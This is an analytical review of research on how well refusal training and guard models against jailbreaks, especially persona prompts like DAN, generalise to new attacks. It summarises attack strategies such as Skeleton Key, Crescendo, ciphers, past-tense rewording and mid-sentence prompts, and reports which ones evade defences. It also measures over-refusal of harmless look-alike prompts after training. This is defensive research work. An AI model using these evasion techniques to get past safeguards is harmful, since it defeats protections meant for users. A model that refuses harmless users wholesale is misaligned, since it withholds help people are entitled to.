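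Training on two thousand examples, about 500 of them styled harmful prompts, brings the ASR on WildJailbreak's own test (the last column) below 10%. Protection against DAN takes about twenty times as much data to reach a similar level. The two tests measure different things, because the WildJailbreak test prompts come from the same pipeline and the same 500 clusters as the training data. Jiang and colleagues describe this test as in-distribution. Reporting only its results would make a small dataset look sufficient.

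The wording of the DAN prompts is held out, because the language models wrote new text from definitions of tactics. The ideas behind the prompts probably aren't, since chatbot users in 2023 were pasting DAN-like prompts into the conversations from which Jiang and colleagues mined their tactics. They also used DAN prompts to train the classifier that filtered out low-risk examples, although that could only affect which synthetic prompts were kept. The test is somewhere between steps 3 and 4 on the novelty scale, because other people wrote the prompts but used familiar devices.

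Training on the DAN prompts themselves worked less well. When Jiang and colleagues added them to the ordinary data in place of WildJailbreak, the ASR on the DAN test fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, but on the WildJailbreak test it was 68.3%, against 71.0% with no safety data. The DAN data may have been smaller or had poorer refusals, so this isn't a fair comparison of the datasets. Still, the improvement on DAN prompts barely carried over to the WildJailbreak test, which is the outcome to worry about when a developer trains on a list of known jailbreaks.

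### Training a model that already refuses

Jiang and colleagues began with a model that had no safety training, but developers more often have a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests and want to fix the remaining failures. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tried this with WildJailbreak on two of Meta's small open chat models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

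To measure how hard each prompt was for a model, they sampled 5,000 styled harmful prompts, had the model answer each one 64 times, and had three guard models vote on whether each answer was harmful. A prompt's harmful rate is the share of its answers judged harmful. They dropped prompts with a rate of zero, which the model already answered safely every time, and prompts with a rate of one, which produced no safe answer to train on. This left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model. The training response for each prompt was one of the model's own safe answers. They then trained on either the hardest half of the prompts or a random half.

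For the mixed versions, they alternated harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes from WildJailbreak that the model had answered. They trained a control model on the same number of plain harmless prompts and no harmful ones.

| Model | Training data | ASR, WildJailbreak test | Refusal, look-alikes | Refusal, plain harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None added | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 8B | Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
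| 8B | Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B | Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| 8B | Hardest half + look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 8B | Random half + look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| 3B | None added | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B | Control | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| 3B | Hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| 3B | Random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| 3B | Hardest half + look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
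| 3B | Random half + look-alikes | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Results were similar on a second set of look-alikes, from a related dataset called WildGuardMix. Across both sets, the models refused 14–22% of look-alikes before training and 74–94% after training on harmful prompts alone. Adding look-alikes to the training data lowered refusal to 30–51% for the 8B model and 52–72% for the 3B model, and the ASR on the WildJailbreak test rose by 2 to 6 points.

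### What this means for 1,000 users

Suppose a service receives 1,000 persona-styled prompts, of which 10 are harmful and 990 are harmless, such as role-play, fiction or a game. Real proportions vary by service and the 1% is an assumption. If a₀ and a₁ are the attack success rates before and after training, and r₀ and r₁ are the refusal rates on look-alikes, then

harmful answers prevented = 10 · (a₀ − a₁)

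additional harmless users refused = 990 · (r₁ − r₀)

For the 8B model trained on the hardest prompts, that is 10 × (0.115 − 0.021) = 0.94 fewer harmful answers and 990 × (0.838 − 0.224) ≈ 608 more refusals of harmless users.

| Model and training data | Harmful answers (of 10) | Prevented | Harmless users refused (of 990) | Additional refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none added | 1.15 | | 222 | |
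| 8B, hardest half | 0.21 | 0.94 | 830 | 608 |
| 8B, hardest half + look-alikes | 0.51 | 0.64 | 485 | 263 |
| 8B, random half + look-alikes | 0.79 | 0.36 | 297 | 75 |
| 3B, none added | 2.01 | | 142 | |
| 3B, hardest half | 0.11 | 1.90 | 891 | 749 |
| 3B, hardest half + look-alikes | 0.34 | 1.67 | 655 | 514 |
| 3B, random half + look-alikes | 0.68 | 1.33 | 519 | 377 |

So the 8B model refuses about 600 more people to prevent roughly one harmful answer. When look-alikes are included, the number of refusals per harmful answer prevented falls but is still high, at about 410 if the harmful prompts are the hardest ones and about 210 if they are a random half.

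These ratios depend heavily on the assumption that 1% of prompts are harmful. If half were harmful, the 8B model trained on the hardest prompts would refuse about 6.5 more harmless users for each harmful answer it prevented, which some developers might accept. The acceptable ratio also depends on what the harmful answer contains. Refusing several hundred text adventure players may be justified to prevent one set of working weapon instructions, but not to prevent one rude poem.

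The 3B figures probably also overstate the benefit of the training. The control model's training included no harmful prompts, yet its ASR still fell from 20.1% to 11.8%. Compared with the control, training on the hardest prompts prevents about 1.1 harmful answers per ten attacks instead of 1.9.

### Why this is evidence of surface learning

Refusal of harmless look-alikes rose by 61 points on the 8B model and 76 on the 3B model. It rose by only 10 and 3 points on the controls, so fine-tuning in general can't explain most of the increase. Learning to recognise harmful intent would not have made the models refuse more look-alikes, so they must have been responding to features that look-alikes share with jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

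That conclusion is correct but incomplete. In the last column of their results, refusal of plain harmless prompts, which look nothing like jailbreaks, also rose, from about 5% to 32% on the 8B model and to 55% on the 3B model. A model that had only learned to recognize the jailbreak style would have kept answering those prompts. Training seems to have produced a strong tendency to refuse jailbreak-styled prompts and a weaker tendency to refuse in general.

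Such a model might still refuse new personas, if only because it treats every persona as an attack, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test on a separate set of human-written personas such as DAN. Jiang and colleagues' model trained without look-alikes refused over half of the look-alikes in testing but still answered 44.3% of the DAN prompts, so over-refusal may not protect against new personas.

### Why look-alikes only partly fix it

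Training on look-alikes worked far better for Jiang and colleagues, whose model refused 1.6% of them after training on all four kinds of data. Gupta and colleagues' best mixed model refused 30%. The number of look-alikes used in training doesn't explain the difference, since Gupta and colleagues used about 1,200 for each model, while about 500 kept refusal at 8.8% in Jiang and colleagues' smallest run.

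Two other differences seem more important. First, Jiang and colleagues trained on the look-alikes alongside 150,000 or more ordinary requests with helpful answers, which kept reinforcing helpfulness, while Gupta and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts and look-alikes. Second, Llama 3 8B already had safety training and refused 22.4% of the look-alikes before any further training. More refusal training strengthens whatever cues the model already uses to decide when to refuse, and those evidently included the prompt's style. Neither paper tests these explanations directly.

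Gupta and colleagues may also have left out the look-alikes that mattered most. They had the model answer each look-alike four times and dropped those it refused every time, because there was no helpful answer to copy. On the 8B model, this removed about 9% of the look-alikes. The model refused 17.5% of all its attempts, so the dropped look-alikes accounted for roughly half of the refusals. The training data thus contained few of the look-alikes that the model refused most consistently, and the model presumably kept refusing them.

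The choice of harmful prompts also involves a trade-off. On the 8B model, training on the hardest half gave a lower ASR than training on a random half (5.1% against 7.9%) but more over-refusal (49.0% against 30.0%). Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts push the model towards blunt refusal, while a broader selection teaches finer distinctions. They also suspect that small models lack the capacity for the task, since the 3B model kept refusing more look-alikes under every mix.

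Mixing leaves less protection than the headline figures suggest. On the harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, the original 8B model had an ASR of 3.2%, the hardest-half mix 2.9% and the random-half mix 4.4%. The random mix, which affects harmless users least, was no safer than the original on this test, although Gupta and colleagues write that the mixed models stay well below the original on all three of their safety tests.

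### What later open models report

The Allen Institute for AI, where several of Jiang's co-authors work, used WildJailbreak to train its Tülu 3 models, which started from Meta's Llama 3.1. The first fine-tuning stage used about 939,000 prompts, including 50,000 from WildJailbreak, according to *Tulu 3* (2024). The safety data also included WildGuardMix and harmless prompts that contrast with ones the model should decline. Removing all the safety data from the 8B model's first stage lowered its average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 but barely changed its scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The developers also found that the contrasting prompts helped reduce over-refusal.

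Protection against DAN weakened in later training. The 8B model refused 88.3% of the DAN test prompts after the first stage, 69.7% after preference training, and 62.0% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The 70B model's refusal rate fell from 93.7% to 69.0% and then to 67.7%, but its score on WildJailbreak's own test fell only from 88.6 to 86.2.

One likely cause is the preference data. GPT-4o scored the candidate responses for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harm. A persona jailbreak is partly a long list of instructions, so a training stage that rewards following instructions could well undo some of the refusals. *Tulu 3* doesn't test this.

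The comparison with other companies' models is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' experiments. On the WildJailbreak test, the finished Tülu 3 70B scored 86.2, compared with 66.0 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 59.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On DAN prompts, Tülu 3 did worst, refusing 67.7%, while Qwen refused 93.3% and Llama 80.0%. Tülu 3 had trained on prompts from the pipeline that produced the WildJailbreak test. Alibaba and Meta may have trained on DAN prompts, which had been public for more than a year, so each model may be good at refusing what its developers collected.

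Larger models can avoid over-refusing look-alikes. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the institute's later 32B reasoning model answered over 99% of WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes. On its own, this figure shows only that the model doesn't refuse whenever it sees a persona, because a model that never refused anything would score 100%.

Some researchers now use WildJailbreak's jailbreak-styled prompts only as a test set, so the model isn't evaluated on the output of the pipeline that trained it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), for example, an attacker model rewrites the dataset's plain prompts during training while the defending model learns to respond.

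Two models trained on the same safety data can still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) applied Tülu 3's fine-tuning, which includes WildJailbreak, to 150 small models. The models came from 75 pretraining runs, three for each of 25 mixtures of pretraining text. Runs with the same mixture differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text. They then tested all the models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

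Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same text. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on a model was still the best after a new pretraining run only 27% of the time. Replacing Tülu 3's safety data in the first fine-tuning stage with other public safety data did not change this pattern.

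These models have one billion parameters or fewer, and the prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another run on the same text about 93% as often. The result still complicates the plan of collecting the personas that break today's model and training the next one to refuse them. The next model comes from a new pretraining run, and some of the personas that work best against it will not have been especially effective against today's model.

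## Fine-tuning on a few attacks and testing on their variants

A developer who can't predict which jailbreaks will work on the next model can wait for one to appear and then train against it quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen as few as one successful example of an attack. They measured protection against both the same attack and altered versions of it.

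The altered versions make the experiment informative about generalisation because Peng and colleagues decided in advance how the test prompts would differ from the training prompts. Shen and colleagues could not do this because they didn't know what OpenAI had trained on, and Jiang and colleagues didn't know how many DAN-like prompts had contributed to their tactics.

### One example and a thousand variants

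The benchmark, RapidResponseBench, uses six attack strategies from the research literature. Each has an altered version that simulates the changes an attacker might make after a developer blocks the original.

| Strategy | General idea | What the altered version changes |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model revises a prompt until the target answers | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
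| ReNeLLM | The request is part of a task, such as completing a table or a program | Uses a paragraph instead of a table or program |
| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks for a warning label in place of a refusal | Adds an instruction about how the answer should begin |
| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of harmful answers | Contains more examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
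| Cipher | The request is in code | Uses a different code |

Peng and colleagues ran every strategy on 100 harmful requests to get training examples and on another 100 to test the same strategy. They tested the altered version of each strategy on a further 100. No request appeared in more than one set.

One example is not enough to train on, so a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote more. It received the example, summarised the strategy behind it, and wrote a new prompt that applied the strategy to a different harmful request. The model repeated this process, called proliferation, 1,000 times per strategy.

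They compared five ways of using these prompts. The most effective was to fine-tune a guard model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, on roughly 6,000 attack prompts and an equal number of harmless ones from WildChat. The guard gives each prompt x a score s(x), and the system blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold t. After training, they set t so that the system would refuse as many prompts as it had before. An attack now succeeds only if it gets past the guard and the main model then answers it:

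ASR = Pr( s(x) ≤ t and the main model gives a harmful answer )

With one observed example per strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions. These are averages over three main models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B).

After training, the ASR averaged over both tests was about 1.3%. If both tests started from the same ASR, these factors imply that it was roughly 37%. Out of 1,000 attempts on each test, about 370 would have succeeded before training. Afterwards, one or two would succeed with the original strategies and about 24 with the altered versions, which is around 16 times as many but still a small share.

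Much of the protection comes from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard on only the observed examples, repeated to make the dataset the same size, the average ASR was 12%, about nine times higher than with the variants. The improvement must therefore have come from the variety of the training data. The quality of the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model to write them instead of the weakest reduced the ASR by about 40%, and among the models in between, a stronger one didn't always give a lower ASR.

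### How different the altered versions were

The altered prompts were outside the training data, but each one modifies a strategy that the guard had trained on, so they belong around steps 2 and 3 of the novelty scale. The 15-fold reduction on these prompts is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than its size suggests.

Some of the altered attacks were closer to the training data than they appear in the table. The altered PAIR prompts add translation, misspelling and random characters, which the original ReNeLLM also uses to disguise requests. The altered Crescendo prompts encode the user's messages, and the training data included coded requests from the Cipher strategy. Since Peng and colleagues trained the guard on all the strategies together, its training data probably contained both parts of each combination, but not in the same prompt.

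A stricter test would leave one strategy out of training, for instance by training on the other five and testing on Skeleton Key. RapidResponseBench doesn't include this test, so it can't show how much a guard trained on known strategies helps against an unknown one.

### What text patterns can and can't do

Another of the five defences, which uses regular expressions, helps in interpreting these results. A regular expression describes a pattern of characters, such as a particular phrase followed by any number. Peng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an expression for every attack prompt, with up to five attempts each, and kept those that matched no harmless prompt in a fixed set. The system blocked any prompt that matched at least one of them.

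A filter like this responds only to surface patterns, not to harm. With one example per strategy, it still reduced the ASR on the original strategies more than 15-fold, but its performance deteriorated much more than the fine-tuned guard's on the altered versions.

A large reduction on new prompts from the same strategy is therefore weak evidence that a defence recognises harmful intent, because a filter that only matches text can achieve it too. The altered versions are a better test, and the guard's smaller drop in performance on them shows that it learned something more general than phrases. It is less clear what it learned. Meta had already trained Llama Guard 2 to recognise harmful content, so fine-tuning may have taught it to apply this knowledge to disguised requests. Or it may have learned a broader idea of what jailbreaks look like, which would also cover altered versions.

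Peng and colleagues' harmless prompts can't be used to tell which of these explanations is right. They were ordinary requests from WildChat, taken after OpenAI's moderation tool and another filter had removed inappropriate content, so a guard could tell them apart from the attack prompts by style alone. Refusals of WildChat prompts rose very little after fine-tuning, which is good for most users, but Peng and colleagues note that this may be partly because the guard became familiar with WildChat. They did not test harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, which Gupta and colleagues' models handled badly.

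The generated prompts may even have pushed the guard towards judging inputs by their style. Peng and colleagues write that the language model often failed to carry over the harmful request. In one of their examples, it was supposed to disguise a request for a bomb, but its prompt asks how to build a warning signal for a community emergency plan. The training data would still have labelled this prompt as an attack. Training on it has the opposite effect to training on a look-alike, because it teaches a guard to flag the style whatever the request is.

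### Guard models and answering models

This result is for a guard, whereas refusal training changes the model that answers. GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral did not change in Peng and colleagues' experiment, so each was as likely as before to answer a jailbreak that got past the guard.

Training a guard is easier in some ways than training an answering model. A guard only has to output a label, so training can't damage its ability to write or reason, and the developer can adjust the threshold afterwards to trade missed attacks against false alarms. An answering model has to begin a refusal, keep to it, and still be helpful on everything else. It has no single threshold to adjust, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to control over-refusal by changing the mix of training data.

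Guards don't automatically generalise better, though. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that OpenAI had placed input filters in front of its o1 models, released in 2024, even for developers using the API. The filters blocked 78% of harmful requests in the present tense on average but only 27% of the same requests reworded in the past tense, even though the rewordings weren't designed to evade the filters.

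### Refusal examples for a different attack

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, come closer to the missing test of an unknown strategy. They placed sample exchanges, each a harmful request followed by a refusal, before the user's prompt, without any fine-tuning, and then attacked the model with Skeleton Key. The table shows the ASR with no examples, with the standard examples of an earlier defence, and with examples of refusing ReNeLLM, another of the six strategies in RapidResponseBench.

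| Refusal examples in the prompt | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 42.9% | 65.3% | 53.4% |
| Standard | 32.6% | 48.0% | 41.2% | 40.6% |
| Refusals of ReNeLLM | 38.8% | 40.8% | 48.0% | 42.5% |

The examples helped a little, but examples of refusing ReNeLLM protected against Skeleton Key no better than the standard examples did. On Qwen, neither set made a clear difference. With just four examples of refusing the tested attack itself, the average attack success rate (ASR) dropped below 10%.

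Fine-tuning on thousands of prompts might transfer better than showing a model a handful of examples in its prompt. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a defence learns to recognise each family of attacks separately. The models could refuse Skeleton Key when given four matching examples, but seeing refusals of another jailbreak did not lead them to refuse it.

Chen and colleagues also built a system that automatically picks the stored examples most similar to the user's prompt. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, it needed only 8 to 16 stored examples of an attack to retrieve the right ones almost every time, even from a pool of up to 50,000. Prompts from the same strategy are so alike that a general-purpose similarity measure can group them. This helps explain why Peng and colleagues' guard, and even their text patterns, did so well on new prompts from the strategies used to develop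 them.

### Prompts that stop mid-sentence

Results are worse when researchers fine-tune the answering model. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied harmful questions that stop mid-sentence. A language model tends to complete the sentence, so it may give harmful content first and refuse only after finishing it. Training that mainly teaches a model how to begin a response doesn't prepare it well for this, because the response begins in the middle of the user's sentence.

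They sorted the endings into nine categories by function. Some lead into a method, others into a numbered step, an example or a hypothetical case. To defend Llama 3.1 8B, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 incomplete harmful prompts paired with refusals. The prompts used only three endings: a bare comma, a phrase that introduces an example, and a phrase that introduces a method. The model was supposed to break off and refuse at once, even if the result was ungrammatical.

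Training on an ending did not always protect against it. The ASR fell substantially for the ending that introduces a method but stayed near its starting level for the other endings in the training data. Kim and colleagues explain this as shortcut learning. The phrase that introduces a method is distinctive, so the model could treat it as a signal to refuse, but a phrase that introduces an example is too common in harmless text to be such a signal.

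Of the endings outside the training data, the model improved on the one that introduces a numbered step. That ending works much like the phrase that introduces a method, so the training may have generalised slightly to a similar phrase. For the rest, Kim and colleagues write in the text that the model became more vulnerable to most unseen categories, with a higher ASR and longer harmful passages before the refusal. But in a figure caption they call the shifts marginal and mention deterioration in several cases. The cautious conclusion is that the training gave little or no protection against most new endings, and may have made the model slightly more vulnerable to some of them.

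Small changes in this experiment are hard to interpret. A response counted as a successful attack if the judge, a 12-billion-parameter model, scored its harmfulness above zero. In a check on one type of ending, the ASR on incomplete prompts was 63.3% by this judge's scores and 47.1% by human ratings.

Surprisingly, the tuned model also improved more on complete questions than on the incomplete ones it had trained on. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between refusing abruptly and continuing the sentence coherently. If so, the model may sometimes recognise a harmful request and still fail to stop partway through a sentence, and more varied training data might not fix that.

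The same training made Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, refuse earlier, but it also raised the model's ASR and reduced the quality of its text. Qwen tends to respond to harmful requests by reinterpreting them as something safe, and Kim and colleagues suspect that teaching it a fixed apology interfered with this tendency. Gupta and colleagues avoided the problem by training each model on its own safe answers.

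How much the vulnerability matters also depends on whether people run the model with its chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Kim and colleagues found that, without the template, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 57.9% on incomplete prompts and 32.9% on complete ones. With the template, which chat applications normally apply, the ASR was 18.2% on incomplete prompts and 16.7% on complete ones. On Qwen3 4B, however, the template increased the ASR on both kinds of prompt and widened the gap between them.

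### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded requests as questions about the past, a much smaller change than leaving a prompt incomplete, and refusal training didn't protect against this either. They also tried the future tense, so we can compare two changes of similar size. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of 20 rewordings worked.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
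|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The future tense was less effective than the past tense on every model, and it hardly worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal data may contain more requests about the future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat a question about the past as a harmless question about history. If the first explanation is right, protection depends on what the training data covers. If the second is right, models consider the request but misjudge it, so training on more varied wording would help less.

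The attack's success varied by topic in a way that gives some support to the idea that models depend on wording. Past-tense requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm succeeded almost every time on most models, but those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content succeeded less often. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think requests on these last three topics contain more words that reveal they are harmful.

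Strings that an algorithm had optimised to break another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Rewriting requests in the past tense, scored by the same judge, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o. OpenAI had evidently improved its defence against the optimised strings, which researchers had published a year earlier, but this didn't help against a simple change of tense.

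Adding past-tense requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data fixed the problem but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Even so, the model trained on the lightest mix, with 2% refusals, compares well with Llama 3 8B. Without any such fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B had a similar attack success rate but refused 19% of harmless requests on related topics, about three times as many.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the tuned models on future-tense requests. That would have been a good way to tell whether GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to recognize harmful requests whatever their tense, or had only learned to refuse past-tense ones too.

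They cite earlier work in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages, and hypothesise that tenses differ because models may represent the same request in two languages in nearly the same way, while different tenses need distinct representations. If that is right, how similar two prompts look to a reader is a poor guide to whether a refusal will generalise from one to the other. Translating a prompt looks like a bigger change than switching its tense, but it may change the model's internal representation less.

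### Measuring distance directly

All the experiments so far define distance by category: the same strategy or an altered one, a familiar ending or a new one. A more direct approach is to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts have similar lists. The distance between two prompts x and x′ is then

d(x, x′) = 1 − cos( e(x), e(x′) )

where e(x) is the embedding of x and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Identical prompts have a distance of 0, and the distance grows as they become less alike.

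Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, use this measure to define a neighbourhood around a harmful request that a model refuses, then look for natural questions within it that the model will answer. They reached an ASR of 82% on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5 without giving any instruction to write a jailbreak or optimising the questions against the target. Because they tried many questions for each request, these rates reflect the questions most likely to succeed, not how the models respond to a typical nearby question.

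Their work shows that the model can answer prompts very similar to ones it refuses. It doesn't show how protection declines as prompts differ more from the training data, because OpenAI has not published what it trained GPT-4 to refuse.

Paul Wang, a researcher at Sorbonne University, designed an experiment of this kind and presented it at a seminar in May 2026. In *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, Wang (2026) selects 47 prompts with many close neighbours from the more than 80,000 jailbreaks in WildJailbreak and trains three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to refuse them. Wang then tests the models on 2,999 other prompts at varied distances from the training prompts, and a larger open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, judges the answers. Wang measures distance with each model's own embeddings, after reducing the number of dimensions. The text of the slides describes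 this design but reports no findings.

The design improves on fixed categories because it can show how protection changes with distance. Comparing the ASR before and after training in each distance band would show where the protection ends. If the reduction in ASR shrinks quickly as distance grows, the models have learned to refuse prompts like the 47 and little else. The test set is large enough to measure this. With ten bands of about 300 prompts each, an ASR of 30% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

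A flat curve would be harder to interpret, because models that refused nearly everything written like a jailbreak, as Gupta and colleagues' models did, would also produce one. Testing the tuned models on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks would show whether they were refusing this broadly.

Embedding distance also doesn't show why two prompts are similar. They may ask about the same crime, or they may use the same character or layout. To find out whether refusal carries over to a new persona, a researcher would have to hold the harmful request constant and vary only the persona, then do the reverse. And since every prompt comes from the same dataset, even the most distant test prompts were written by the same language models using the same set of tactics, so none would be as new as a persona written by somebody else.

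### Why some defences generalised and others did not

| Experiment | What the researchers trained | Generalised to | Did not generalise to | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A guard, on generated variants of six strategies | Altered versions of the same six | Not tested on other strategies | In some prompts |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing; refusal examples in the prompt | New prompts from the same strategy | Skeleton Key, from refusals of ReNeLLM | Not tested separately |
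| Kim and colleagues | The answering model, on three sentence endings | One similar ending | Most other endings | None |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | The answering model, on past-tense requests | New past-tense requests | Not tested on other tenses | None |

Every success in the table came when the training data included something from the same family as the test prompt, or from a family with nearly the same function. Protection was weak or absent when the test prompt came from any other family, although only the Chen and Kim experiments here tested this after adding refusals of a particular attack.

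Variety within the attack family also helped. Peng and colleagues' guard was trained on 1,000 versions of each strategy, and without them its attack success rate was nine times higher. Kim and colleagues also used 1,000 prompts, but these had only three different endings, so a model could do well in training by recognizing a few fixed words. Their best result was on the ending with the most distinctive wording, which suggests that the model relied on those words.

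The evidence that guards generalise and answering models don't is thin. No experiment trained both on the same data, and OpenAI's input filters for o1 missed most past-tense requests. Harmless training data may also matter. Peng and colleagues trained on as many harmless prompts as attacks, while Kim and colleagues trained only on refusals, but their experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of harmless data. Jiang and colleagues' runs with and without look-alikes are better evidence about that effect.

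None of these experiments held out a persona for testing. Peng and colleagues' prompts come closest. One of the generated examples they print is a screenplay whose hero needs instructions for a crime, and another tells the model that it is a research assistant in a controlled study. Both use devices common in persona jailbreaks, but Peng and colleagues don't report results for such prompts separately. The sample prompt in Wang's slides describes a morally ambiguous hacker, so a test on WildJailbreak would also include characters, mixed with other techniques.

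Applying these results to personas is therefore an inference. DAN under another name, or with an extra paragraph of rules, resembles the altered versions in RapidResponseBench, and a guard trained on generated variants of DAN would probably catch most such prompts. A persona that relies on a different technique is more like Skeleton Key used against a model trained to refuse only ReNeLLM. This evidence suggests that training would give little protection against such a persona until the training data included an example of the new prompt.

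A developer first needs an example of the attack, which can take months to arrive, as with the Discord prompts that Shen and colleagues tracked. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that responding after an attack appears suits only some risks. A developer can tolerate a few harmful answers before retraining the model if each does limited damage. When a single answer could cause serious harm, retraining comes too late to prevent it, even if the model then blocks the variants that follow.

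## Whether new jailbreaks recombine old techniques

A persona that relies on an unfamiliar technique is the hardest case for a model trained on known jailbreaks. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (ICLR 2026) that attackers rarely invent techniques and mostly combine existing ones. If so, a developer can protect a model against jailbreaks that nobody has written yet by training it on many combinations of known techniques.

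For refusal training on combinations of old techniques to protect against new jailbreaks, three things must be true. It must be possible to describe new attacks as combinations of those techniques. Attacks with the same description must affect the model in the same way, because training changes the model and not the description. Training on some combinations must also protect against the rest, since no developer can train on all of them.

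### A dictionary of jailbreak techniques

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues started from 32 papers on jailbreak attacks, published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated pipeline took plain harmful requests and their jailbreak versions and listed the techniques used, 16,901 in total. Some overlapped, as with two separately published attacks that both disguise the request as academic work. The paper compresses the list into a "jailbreak dictionary" of about 397 basic techniques, with descriptions written by a language model.

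The general method is called sparse dictionary learning. In its standard form, it represents each of N techniques as a list of numbers xⱼ and looks for a smaller set of basic lists, the columns of a matrix D, so that a few of them add up to something close to each technique:

minimise over D and α₁ … α_N: Σⱼ ( ‖xⱼ − Dαⱼ‖² + λ‖αⱼ‖₁ )

The vector αⱼ holds the weight of each basic technique in technique j. The first term measures how far the weighted sum is from the original. The second term grows with the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives descriptions that use fewer basic techniques but fit less well.

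To find out whether a later technique z is new, a researcher keeps D fixed and solves only for the weights:

minimise over α: ‖z − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

The jailbreak is a recombination if a few old techniques reproduce z closely, and at least partly new if the fit is poor or takes many of them.

### Rebuilding later attacks from earlier ones

Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to reconstruct techniques from later attacks. Reconstructing an unseen technique took only five to seven basic techniques on average. The quality of the reconstructions improved as the dictionary covered more of the earlier attacks, then levelled off. The researchers take this as a sign that later attacks contributed less and less that was new.

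The test is sensible because the cut-off date ensures that the dictionary isn't built from the attacks used to test it. But the last papers date from November 2024, so the later attacks appeared within about three and a half months of the cut-off, and researchers who publish attacks read each other's work. Levelling off over such a short period doesn't rule out a new kind of attack a year later.

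The number of techniques also depends on how finely someone sorts them. WildJailbreak's tactics fell into 5,688 clusters, while this dictionary has 397 entries. With broad enough entries, such as "gives a false reason for asking", almost any jailbreak would count as a recombination. Researchers could test for this by reconstructing harmless prompts, such as ordinary fiction requests, from the same dictionary. If harmless prompts fit as well as jailbreaks do, the dictionary is a general vocabulary for describing prompts, and a good fit is little evidence that a jailbreak recombines old techniques.

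Five to seven entries describe only a single technique, and a whole jailbreak may use several. A technique that takes six old ones to describe may be old in about the same sense as a new English word, whose letters are all old but don't help much in guessing what it means.

These objections weaken the claim but don't refute it. Reuse is especially easy to see in personas. Renaming DAN barely changes the attack, and the statements that made the AIM character effective could go into any script. Most new personas will probably use techniques a developer could already have listed.

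### Training on combinations

Dabas and colleagues use the dictionary to generate training data with a method called Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT). The method rewrites a plain harmful request to combine several techniques from the dictionary. One of their examples combines a demand for runnable code with a story that gives the user some authority. The model trains on many such mixtures instead of on particular published jailbreaks.

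WildJailbreak used much the same recipe. What ASCoT adds is a test on attack families that its dictionary did not include.

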